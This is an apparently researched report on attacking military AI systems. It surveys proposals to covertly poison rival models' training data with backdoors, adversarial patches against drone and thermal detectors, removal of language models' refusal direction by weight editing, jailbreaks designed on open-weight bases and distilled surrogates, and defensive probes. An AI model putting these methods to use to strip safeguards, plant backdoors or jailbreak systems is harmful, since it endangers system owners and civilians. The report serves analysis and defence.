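Americans have proposed much the same against China. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls for an official doctrine with four parts. One is polluting China's large language models. Another is looking for flaws using Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their internal communications. If two PLA departments barely talk to each other, the connection between their software may be a good target. The other two parts are exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders and attacking AI hardware with radio-frequency weapons, which can burn out circuits whatever they are computing. Only the pollution of language models clearly draws on machine-learning research.

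Polluting the models might harm the PLA. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. Probasco and colleagues more cautiously recommend that the United States invest in deception and in ways to counter China's AI-enabled sensors. America's partners are also interested. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, a 2026 Taiwanese naval journal article on Chinese wargaming, lists counter-AI as a keyword and urges Taiwan to build its own AI platforms.

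The most detailed American proposal comes from Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rival military AI, in peacetime if necessary. A Chinese drone's vision model might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti's views are his own, not the Army's, and he doesn't say that any such operation has taken place.

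His techniques come straight from the research literature. They include backdoors, label flipping (giving training examples the wrong labels), and small distortions added over a long period so that no single change looks suspicious. His list is much like the one in the PLA researchers' 2024 study, and neither he nor they show that the methods would work on a particular military system. He writes that poisoned data may raise the probability that a model misidentifies a vehicle but can't ensure it.

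Published papers don't give an attacker access, which Conti thinks is best obtained through people. He judges that recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would be the option most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and dangerous. He points to the many Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States, over 90 percent of whom stay after graduating. That figure weakens his case somewhat, because graduates who stay aren't working on the PLA's training data. An insider who can edit the labels directly needs little help from research, except to avoid the data-quality checks and anomaly detection that Conti says China and Russia are developing.

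Conti also thinks poisoning could work by destroying trust. If Chinese commanders suspected their targeting software, they might go back to slower human methods even if the software was sound. Published research could have some of this effect even if no one attacks the software, because any officer, Chinese or American, who has read that backdoors are hard to find has a reason to doubt a model that nobody has tampered with.

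### Would it be legal?

Conti bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must approve such action in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, and he cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a precedent for this arrangement.

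Poisoning a rival's targeting model fits that definition fairly easily. Conti's reading of the Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities is less convincing. He concedes that the manual doesn't define specific cyber techniques, but he takes its permission to access or exploit foreign military technology to cover degrading that technology. Spies normally want a system they exploit to keep working, so the legal authority to sabotage one would have to come mostly from the presidential finding. Conti also writes about American authority and doesn't discuss whether China could treat the operation as a violation of its sovereignty, which it presumably would.

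The law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but Conti would follow its principles as a matter of policy. Under the principle of distinction, the United States would poison a model that identifies military vehicles and leave civilian systems alone. Keeping the two separate is feasible if the PLA trains the model on its own data. It is much harder with a language model that civilians also use, because a falsehood planted in the public text it learns from would reach them too. The proposal to pollute Chinese language models is the clearest example of this problem. Bresnick and Probasco warn in *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data as a military strategy could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data.

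Poisoning a targeting model could also raise a proportionality problem, because the model might ignore an American truck and fire at a bus. Conti proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Crude mislabelling isn't that precise, so an American planner who followed his legal advice would need a well-made backdoor, and would depend more on published research than one who only wanted the enemy's AI to fail. Even then, Conti warns, China might blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians, particularly if China found evidence of tampering.

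Poisoning AI systems that interpret world events could be even more dangerous. Probasco and colleagues warn that growing reliance on such systems could make escalation harder to control, even without sabotage. If American operators corrupted the news data behind a Chinese forecasting system, the system might wrongly classify a routine naval exercise as preparation for an attack. American diplomats trying to calm the crisis might not know that their own side had caused the error, because the operation would be secret from most of them.

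## Do published attacks on machine vision work in the field?

Published attacks sometimes work at short range. Researchers have used printed patterns and strips of foil to hide real cars and people from detection software. But their cameras were mostly within 60 metres, and they had usually designed the pattern against the same software they tested it on. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried to hide a Jeep from a drone, but the pattern stopped working at an altitude of about 30 metres.

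### How to calculate an adversarial example

A vision model turns an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error, or loss. An attacker who has the weights can leave them alone and adjust the image instead, to make the loss as large as possible. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

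maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f is the model, L is the loss, and ε is the most that any one pixel may change. A small ε keeps the change hard to see.

A linear model shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.1. The attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by only about 0.001, but together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a rise from −5 to +5 increases the model's confidence from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically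 moving the score by about 0.1.

Deep networks respond roughly linearly to small changes in their input. The attacker works out which way to shift each pixel, takes a small step, recalculates, and repeats, trimming any change that exceeds a set limit. Lohn used this method, called projected gradient descent, to change a classifier's label for an image of Healy Hall from "castle" to "triceratops". Before the attack, the next most likely labels were "palace" and "monastery", so the classifier had identified the right sort of building.

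### From an image file to a real object

Lohn could edit the picture directly, but someone hiding a vehicle usually has to change the vehicle's appearance, with no control over the camera's angle and distance or the light.

A printed patch requires a different calculation, because it can use any colours but only within a limited area, and it has to keep working despite movement. In the linear example, if the camera shifts so that the pattern lands one pixel to the side, every change is multiplied by the wrong weight. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect falls from 10 to about 0.1. Researchers therefore simulate many views of the object, with random changes in angle, size and lighting, and maximise the average loss over all of them. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any single view than one made for that view, but it works in more views.

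*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested printed patches on real cars. The researchers' program designed the patches to minimise the detector's highest score for the presence of an object, with penalties for colours a printer couldn't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They put poster-sized patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor window, at 40 metres, and from a drone at 60 metres. The drop in the detector's score depended heavily on the setting, ranging from 25 percent for the white car in a sunny car park to 80 percent for the same car in a shaded street. A lower score doesn't always hide the car, because the detector still reports anything above its threshold.

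Du and colleagues also laid printed strips on the ground around the cars. The strips did better than roof patches in digital tests on the street scene, but worse outdoors. A roof patch moves with the car, while strips have to lie in the right place relative to it.

The 2021 test remains one of the few published on full-size vehicles filmed from the air. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital comparisons, but its outdoor results are from the 2021 test.

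### RAND's Jeep

Zhang and colleagues started from a scenario in which US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using ordinary cameras, radar images and intercepted communications. Software scans all three, and people confirm what it finds. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

Their first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know about a model. They trained a small classifier that correctly labelled 73 percent of test images, then altered the images in five ways, each assuming the attacker had different knowledge of the classifier. Using the exact weights cut accuracy to 8 percent, and using a surrogate model with a different design and different training data still cut it to 18 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave its owner very little protection. But the test used tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and the attacker could change every pixel.

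For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through scrub and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had the weights of all three detectors they used. When they added patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Physical patches caused errors only at low altitude, where one detector, for example, reported two objects instead of one Jeep. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch at least the size of a football field.

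In images from good commercial satellites, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, Du and colleagues' roof patch would measure roughly four pixels by three, so hardly any of its pattern would survive.

Du and colleagues' patches worked from twice the height at which RAND's failed, probably because the conditions were easier. Du and colleagues designed their patches using images taken in the same street and car park where they tested them, and from the same heights. RAND's patches had to work across changing altitudes and terrain, and two of its detectors were trained on satellite images of towns. A real attacker would face conditions closer to RAND's, since an army can't choose how high the enemy's drone flies.

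One of RAND's arguments overstates how quickly a detector would find a vehicle hidden by a patch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if the patch worked 99 percent of the time, the detector would spot a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames per second. They assume that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

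In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*, an essay from NATO's air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) is more worried than RAND. He argues that armies most want to use AI in places the enemy controls, where the enemy has time to prepare attacks. In those places the enemy controls the ground and the vehicles on it, but still doesn't control the camera.

Small attack drones are easier to fool with these patterns than surveillance aircraft, because the drones fly low and end up next to the vehicle. The pattern may still come into view too late. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second can't distinguish the pattern until it is 30 metres away, it has 1.5 seconds left before impact, and its software may already be tracking the vehicle.

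### What tests in 2025 and 2026 add

The most significant new test is Chinese and concerns thermal cameras. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), mainly from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, present their patch as a way to help military assets survive on the battlefield. They build on openly published attacks, which they cite by name, and use an open dataset of thermal street scenes. This is much stronger evidence that Chinese military researchers use the open literature than a list of attack types in a PLA study.

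A thermal camera measures the heat a surface gives off, which depends on its material as well as its temperature, so foil on a warm body looks cold. Chen and colleagues calculated a pattern of cold and warm squares, built it from foil and insulating tape, and attached it to people's upper bodies. Indoors, with the camera 2 to 8 metres away, the detector missed the wearer 94 percent of the time. It missed the wearer 82 percent of the time in a field and 53 percent in a city. Patterns designed for one background did better there and worse elsewhere. One designed for fields worked 91 percent of the time in a field but 31 percent in a city.

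They therefore built a panel of 24 cells that changes its pattern by using voltage to control how much heat each cell gives off. With the right pattern for each setting, the panel succeeded 82 percent of the time in the field and 56 percent in the city. It did worse than foil made for the same background, but its wearer could switch patterns while moving. The tests involved one person at a time, so they provide little evidence about tanks, which have hot engines and exhausts, or about cameras hundreds of metres away.

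Many recent tests of vehicle camouflage use model cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected the pattern onto 3D-printed cars and photographed them with a phone. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) was more realistic. It covered a full-size Audi in camouflage and tested it against software that combines images from several cameras. But the cameras viewed the car from the road, as a driverless car would, rather than from above, as a drone would.

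Radar attacks are less proven in the field. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path, works at night and through cloud. Few people can read the images, so owners have a strong reason to rely on software. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), which the US Air Force's research office supported, states that nobody has yet published a complete flight test of such an attack. The study simulated four corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles to return a strong echo, on and around military vehicles. With optimised positions and angles, the reflectors made the classifier mislabel the vehicle 69 percent of the time, without the attacker knowing where the radar would be. Eight reflectors raised this to 82 percent.

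The simulation left out some of the ways radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the reflectors. A crew would also have to place each reflector precisely, possibly where it blocked a hatch or a sensor, and realign the set if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings. A misleading label is also less useful than invisibility, because the radar's owner still knows something is there.

### Several sensors and a human reviewer

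Some attacks can now fool thermal and ordinary cameras together, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026). In 2022, Zhang and colleagues could still say that attacks worked on only one type of sensor at a time. The combined attacks may be weaker as a result. In Chen and colleagues' digital comparison, one such design fooled the thermal detector 21 percent of the time, against 81 percent for their own design. Researchers who run such comparisons tend to get better results for their own designs, however. Neither kind of patch would hide a vehicle from radar.

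Adding sensors helps only if the software combines their data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser sensor, and nobody was attacking it. The software reclassified the woman at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding its record of her movement each time, and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

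The clearest case of an attack working against a complete product is Tencent's 2019 Tesla demonstration. Lohn reports that a small sticker on the road, easily mistaken for a smudge of paint, made the car veer. A company can buy a Tesla and practise on it for months, which is much harder to do with another country's targeting system. Tencent also needed the car to make only one bad turn, while someone hiding a vehicle has to keep fooling the software for as long as the vehicle is in a camera's view.

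Human review catches false detections much better than missed ones. In RAND's scenario, as in Maven, people check what the software has found. They might notice that a supposed missile launcher is an inflatable, but nobody reviews a launcher that the software missed. Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved because they can recognise an attack. To catch a hidden vehicle, however, they would also have to check a sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

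If someone does look, the pattern may reveal the vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) mentions that some existing designs look suspicious, and several groups are trying to make their designs look more like ordinary camouflage.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who has the model has a good chance of fooling it at close range. Russian spies stole the development kit for a military drone's vision system. If the kit included the model, they could print a pattern, film it from many angles, and revise it until it worked. They would still face the resolution limits that made RAND's attack fail, even though RAND also had the weights.

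An attacker who has only a similar model can't be sure an attack will work on the real target. Chen and colleagues tried their thermal attack on six other detectors, and its success rate ranged from 24 to 86 percent. In Lemeire and colleagues' simulations, reflectors designed against one radar classifier did even better against a second, at 77 percent, but most other combinations did worse than attacks on a known model. Designing against many models at once may improve the odds. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage made this way and tested on a 1:18 scale car succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three groups of models. A tank crew can't tell from such averages whether the pattern will fool the particular drone overhead, and can't safely find out by trial and error.

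Knowing only the type of sensor helps the attacker much less. An army might know that the enemy uses thermal cameras but not what software analyzes the images or what data that software was trained on. The published tests don't really cover this case, since even RAND's least informed attacker trained the surrogate on pictures from the same collection as the target's training data. The army could still copy a published pattern and hope it works, but it would do better to start with methods that work on any thermal camera, such as insulating covers and smoke.

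### The gain over ordinary deception

Several of the studies compared their attack with something cruder.

| Test | Measure | No attack | Optimised attack | Cruder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars from above, digital (Woo and Lee) | Detector's accuracy score | 56 | 6, with a roof patch | 20, with a random pattern on the roof |
| People in thermal images, digital (Chen and colleagues) | Share of people missed because of the patch | – | 81% | 5%, with randomly placed patches |
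| Vehicles on radar, simulated (Lemeire and colleagues) | Share mislabelled because of the reflectors | – | 69% | 7%, with reflectors placed at random |
| Voices on intercepted radio, digital (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of speakers identified | 82% | 70% | 32%, with a slightly lower sampling rate |

The first three rows show that the calculation matters, because random patterns do much less. But no army hides its vehicles under random patterns. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, a plain cold rectangle worked better than randomly placed patches, but the calculated pattern outperformed it by what appear to be 41 percentage points. None of these studies reports a comparison with a good camouflage net or a convincing inflatable, which would also fool a human.

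In the voice test, the cruder method of lowering the sampling rate by 10 percent worked better than the adversarial attack. The change was unnoticeable to a listener and required no knowledge of the enemy's model. The comparison was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues used an adversarial attack designed to disrupt transcription rather than speaker identification. They conclude that there are often cheaper and more practical methods than adversarial attacks.

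An adversarial pattern is most useful on something that has to stay in the open and keep working, such as a truck on a road, which can't drive under a net or disguise its location. Since an army has to paint its trucks anyway, a pattern that sometimes fools a drone might be worth having. But it could lose its value quickly once the enemy photographs it and trains the detector on the images. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, putting a corner reflector on each vehicle lowered their radar detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images that included the reflectors raised the score to 56.

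## Are interpretability findings useful to an attacker without the model's weights?

Interpretability findings give an attacker without the model's weights little direct help, because they describe values inside a particular model that the attacker can't access or change. They can help indirectly if the attacker has a similar model and uses its internal values to design inputs for the target. In published tests, this has worked best when the target was built from an open-weight model that the attacker had downloaded.

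### What researchers look for inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every word or piece of a word, it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and each layer adds its own results to those numbers. Interpretability researchers study these internal values.

Many traits of a text seem to correspond to a *direction*, a combination of the model's internal values that increases as the trait gets stronger. There might be a direction for formality, for example. A *feature* is any internal pattern that a researcher can match to a concept, such as German text. A *circuit* is a group of components that work together to produce a behaviour, such as closing a bracket opened earlier in the text. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the internal values and predicts something about the text, such as whether it contains a request for help. Unlike activation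 steering, a probe doesn't change the model's behaviour.

### Steering with two numbers

Imagine a model with only two internal values at some layer. A researcher runs a set of formal prompts through it and gets an average of (5, 2), then runs casual prompts and gets an average of (2, 3). The difference, (3, −1), is the steering vector for formality. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives the general recipe:

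v = (average of h on one set of prompts) − (average of h on the other set)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of internal values, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength.

Suppose the model's later layers measure formality by subtracting the second number from the first. A new casual message produces (2, 4), which scores −2. Adding the vector at strength 1 gives (5, 3), which scores +2, so the reply is formal. At strength 3 the values become (11, 1), well outside the range the original prompts produced, and the reply may stop making sense.

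The vector's quality depends on the two sets of prompts used to compute it. *AutoLexSteer* warns that these sets often differ in unintended ways, such as length or layout. If the formal prompts were also longer, the researcher might end up with a vector for length instead of formality.

Steering requires control of the software that runs the model, because that software has to add the vector at every step while the model writes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) points out that a person using a chat interface can't do this. An intruder with that control usually has easier options. In the earlier border agency example, an intruder on the servers could delete every report that mentions the bridging unit, rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, or edit the summary before an analyst opens it. Retraining the model has a longer-lasting effect than any of these.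 *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) ranks it as the deepest kind of white-box attack and cites work in which a small number of harmful examples significantly weakened a model's safety training.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known finding of this kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, with one model declining to list the health benefits of yoga.

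They could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion of them. On a standard set of harmful requests, edited Qwen models complied about 80 percent of the time. Edited Llama 2 models complied 4 to 23 percent of the time with their usual safety instructions in place, but 61 to 80 percent without them.

A single direction is often enough to switch refusals off, but later research shows that it doesn't fully explain them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own direction, though they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that could control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a model's detection of harmful requests from its refusal of them.

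Anyone who holds an open-weight model can use this finding to misuse it. Arditi and colleagues thought the finding made little difference to the overall risk, because people could already remove refusals by retraining. That judgement matters to the debate over publishing such work, but less to a counter-AI operation. An enemy would gain more by making an analyst's assistant refuse everything than by removing its refusals, but someone with enough access to do that could also turn the assistant off.

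### Why a vector doesn't work on another model

A second model could behave exactly like the first but store its two numbers in the opposite order, so that it measures formality by subtracting the first number from the second. The casual message produces (4, 2), which again scores −2. Adding the first model's vector gives (7, 1), which scores −6, so the reply becomes more casual.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the second model's values are a random rotation of the first's, a vector copied from the first is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect is about √(2/πH) of the original, where H is the number of values in the vector. For a vector of 4,096 values, that is just over 1 percent. Text does transfer, because the two models give the same answers to the same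 words, so a sentence that makes one of them formal will do the same to the other.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and colleagues designed attacks that feed lists of numbers straight into a language model in place of words. These attacks almost always failed on independently developed models that use lists of the same length.

Researchers can translate a vector from one model to another if they have both. *PRISM* (2026) runs the same harmless prompts through two models and learns how one set of internal values maps to the other. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports success within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), translated vectors made a model answer in some foreign languages but not others, and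 did worse at making it follow instructions about format. An outsider lacks the target's internal values, which are needed to learn the translation, and could not insert the vector even if the translation were perfect.

### Using internal values to design text

An outsider can still send text, so interpretability findings could be useful if studying one model's internals helps to write text that works on another. Akar tested the first step, turning knowledge of a model's internals into text, by searching for strings that would have the same effect as a steering vector. On a small Gemma model, a vector for answering in German worked on 90 percent of prompts, and strings designed to imitate it worked on 87 percent. The vector against refusal was harder to imitate. It produced harmful answers to 50 percent of harmful requests, compared with 27 percent for the strings.

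The German strings transferred unevenly between models. One from a small Qwen model worked 95 percent of the time on an older Qwen of similar size and 60 percent on a larger one. One from the small Gemma worked 5 percent of the time on a larger Gemma. When Akar had another language model rewrite the Gemma string as readable text partway through the search, the final string worked on the larger Gemma every time. A fluent request for German probably transfers well because both models understand it, but a person could write one without looking inside any model.

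Success rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, report success rates of 80 to 95 percent on recent open models whose weights they had. Akar judged their outputs with a different classifier and got substantially lower rates. In Akar's own tests, checking only for refusal phrases gave about twice the success rate of checking for harmful content, because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless.

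Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, come closest to testing whether an attacker can use one model's internals to attack a closed model. They used a small Qwen model's internal values to select inputs that might make a model ignore its developer's instructions. They call this prompt injection, although the attacker types to the model directly. Their headline success rate of 49.6 percent includes results on the Qwen model itself. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose weights they didn't have, the rate was 23.2 percent, the same as for the prompts they started with. On two further tasks, their method raised the rate from 20 to 34 percent, but prompts written by human experts reached 32 percent. Studying the Qwen model's internals therefore helped them very little against the closed model.

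Other attacks designed on surrogates sometimes transfer to closed models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), early automated jailbreaks succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude, and more than 85 percent on GPT-3.5. *JailBound* (2026) reports lower rates for attacks designed on an open Qwen model, at 21 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 percent on GPT-4.1 and 36 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models date from 2025, but the tests used different requests and judges, so better defences may not explain the whole drop. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, reports an average of about 43 percent for the method that transfers best, and attributes the transfer to behaviour that language models share. An attacker can exploit shared behaviour without knowing which internal values produce it.

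### When the target comes from an open-weight model

An attacker does much better with the target's own base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) assumed conditions much like those facing a foreign service outside a classified network. The attacker has the base model's weights and knows that the owner started from it, but has never seen the finished system, can't query it and gets no feedback. Tan and colleagues made 40 targets by retraining each of eight open-weight models for five purposes, including mathematics and programming.

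The researchers then designed jailbreaks using the internal values of the base models and of other versions they had retrained themselves. Average success against the unseen targets ranged from 63 to 89 percent, depending on the base, compared with 0 to 40 percent for methods that didn't use the base. For one Llama model, a probe that read only the base's internal values predicted with about 75 percent accuracy whether a jailbreak would also work on an unseen retrained version. Such a prediction would be valuable to a foreign service because it can't test the jailbreak on the target.

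Retraining probably leaves so much intact because it changes the model's internal values so little. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one Llama model and compared their internal values. The similarity between any two versions was above 0.9, where 1 means the values point in the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on internal values transferred consistently between these versions, though they had failed between unrelated models.

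Tan and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to a military system. They measured jailbreaks on fairly small and now old base models, which they had retrained on public datasets. A rival would need to put the text in a document and get the model to mislead its own user, which Tan and colleagues didn't test. The surrounding system might also filter the document out.

Still, Maven's users face some version of this risk because a rival knows that the system uses Nemotron. The rival doesn't know which version, how the vendors retrained it, or whether a particular question goes to Nemotron or to one of Google's closed models. Owners could make the rival's work harder simply by not announcing which base models they use.

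### Copying a closed model through its answers

If the base model is closed, the attacker can try to make a surrogate resemble it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using only the teacher's outputs. Elbaum argues that Chinese companies have used distillation to narrow the gap with American ones, and cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 to reproduce much of a model's ability to follow instructions. He is concerned that rivals will gain equally capable models, but an attacker can also use a student as a surrogate for designing attacks.

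Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first compared 20 open-weight models, measuring similarity by whether the same harmless prompts were close neighbours in both models' internals. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model usually worked on others with similar internals. Every highly similar pair shared weaknesses, as did some dissimilar pairs.

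They then trained three student models on answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity between student and teacher was from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks designed on each student became more likely to work on its teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful question. A company can't prevent this by training its model to refuse harmful requests, because the instructions are harmless. It would have to notice that someone was collecting answers in bulk.

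All of the teachers were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a leading closed model is unknown. A foreign service would also be copying the public version of the model, so an attack would have to transfer from the student to the public model and then to the military's copy, losing some effectiveness each time.

Elbaum wants AI companies to give the Pentagon a period of exclusive access to new models before releasing them to the public. He proposes this to preserve America's lead, but it would also give rivals less time to study a public model related to the one the military uses. However, fewer independent researchers would have tested the model by the time soldiers began to rely on it.

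Lohn describes a related threat to owners who let outsiders query a model. An attacker who studies the model's responses may learn details of its training data, which is especially serious if that data is classified.

### Theft

An attacker who steals the weights no longer needs a surrogate model. Lohn suggests that someone who wants to fool a spy drone could break into the company that designs it to look for the model. The Russian theft of a drone's vision kit shows that spies go after such material.

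Tan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from having the target's exact weights. One older jailbreak method succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time when it used the target's own weights, but only 9 to 40 percent of the time when it used only the weights of the target's base model. Their own method, which made better use of internal values, needed only the base model's weights, yet for all eight base models it succeeded more often than the older method did with the target's weights. An attacker whose target comes from an open-weight model may therefore gain as much from better analysis as from stealing the target's weights.

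Someone who steals a model's weights can practise attacks on an identical copy for as long as necessary without the owner noticing, then send the owner's model an input that works. They still can't use the weights to steer the owner's copy directly. The stolen weights become less useful when the owner replaces the model, unless the replacement is built on the same base model.

### Insiders and suppliers

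Only an insider or supplier who can alter the weights could apply interpretability findings directly to the target. Such a change can have little effect on a model's other abilities, as Arditi and colleagues showed with an edit that removes refusals. For the largest model in each family, scores on three of the four general tests they highlight stayed within 1.5 points of the original, while scores on the fourth, which measures truthfulness, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. An owner who relied on ordinary performance tests could easily miss an edit like this.

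The owner can detect later tampering by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's, but this doesn't help if one of the developer's employees made the change. Making a model overlook one country's bridging units is also a far more specific change than removing its refusals, and none of these studies demonstrates anything that specific. An insider might find it easier to retrain the model on doctored examples.

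Some companies let customers retrain a closed model through an online service without giving them its weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) argues that models offered this way would remain vulnerable even if developers could prevent all jailbreaking by prompt. The companies screen customers' training data to prevent harmful retraining, but a foreign customer who got past the screening would corrupt only its own version of the model, not the military's.

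### What defenders can do with the same findings

A defender can use interpretability directly on the model it runs. An attacker usually doesn't have that model, so it has to study other models and rely on the findings transferring.

Probes are the most immediate use. Li and colleagues mention TaskTracker, a 2024 system by Abdelnabi and others that compares a model's internal values on clean and hostile inputs to detect whether it has departed from its assigned task. This suits the planted-document problem well, because an instruction to leave something out of a summary looks harmless but changes the task. For jailbreaks, the study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally after an attacker has suppressed its refusal, so a probe could flag the request even as the model complies.

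False alarms limit how useful a probe is to an intelligence agency. If 10 of 100,000 incoming documents contain hostile instructions, a probe that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents would flag nine hostile documents and about 1,000 clean ones. Analysts could check that many, but an enemy could increase the number by sending fake injections.

Finding a backdoor is harder because the owner doesn't know the trigger and so has no examples of it to compare with normal inputs. A model with a backdoor must somehow detect the trigger, and researchers, including those in the US government's TrojAI programme, look for signs of this. An owner who removes one suspicious pattern might still leave part of the backdoor behind, just as removing one direction in *There Is More to Refusal* left other components of refusal in place.

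Owners need white-box access to use interpretability methods on their systems. The Pentagon can run its own probes on Nemotron, but for closed models it depends on the vendors to run them or give it access. An open-weight base makes a system easier for both the rival and the owner to study. The owner also knows exactly how the finished version differs from the public one, which is an advantage if it has staff who can use that knowledge.

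Transfer can help defenders too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes trying prompts on small models first, because a jailbreak that works on a large model may also work on a small one and be detected there. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. They argue that safeguards trained into the weights will remain exposed to attackers who distil the model, whereas an owner can upgrade an external classifier without changing the model.

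### A ladder of access

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What interpretability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the running model, or the power to alter its weights | Change its answers directly | Steering and narrow edits, though simpler tampering often works as well |
| A copy of the exact weights | Practise on an identical model in private | Guidance in designing inputs, with no need for transfer |
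| The open-weight base, but no access to the finished system | Practise on a close relative | A large advantage in published jailbreak tests |
| Queries to the target or its commercial relative | Use trial and error, or train a student on the answers | Some help, through a student that resembles the target |
| An unrelated open-weight model | Design inputs and hope that they transfer | Little or nothing in the best test on a closed model |
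| No queries, no knowledge of the base, and no way to get material into the system | Almost nothing without a spy or a break-in | Nothing |

Cutting a network off from the internet deprives a rival of feedback, but doesn't by itself put a system on the bottom rung. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' tests couldn't query the targets either, and succeeded by knowing their base model. A classified assistant also has to read outside material to be useful, including documents captured from the enemy. To get close to the bottom rung, the owner would have to keep the base model secret and screen all incoming material.

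## What has poisoning research shown an attacker can do?

Researchers have shown that 250 planted documents can make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contains a chosen phrase. With far more planted text, they have made an AI agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program. In these experiments, the researchers put the planted text into the training data themselves, and no experiment poisoned a commercial or military model through the open web.

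A foreign service might want to poison a rival's training data because it usually can't edit the model's weights directly. If it can plant the right text, the developer's own training will change the weights in the way the service wants.

### How poison gets into the weights

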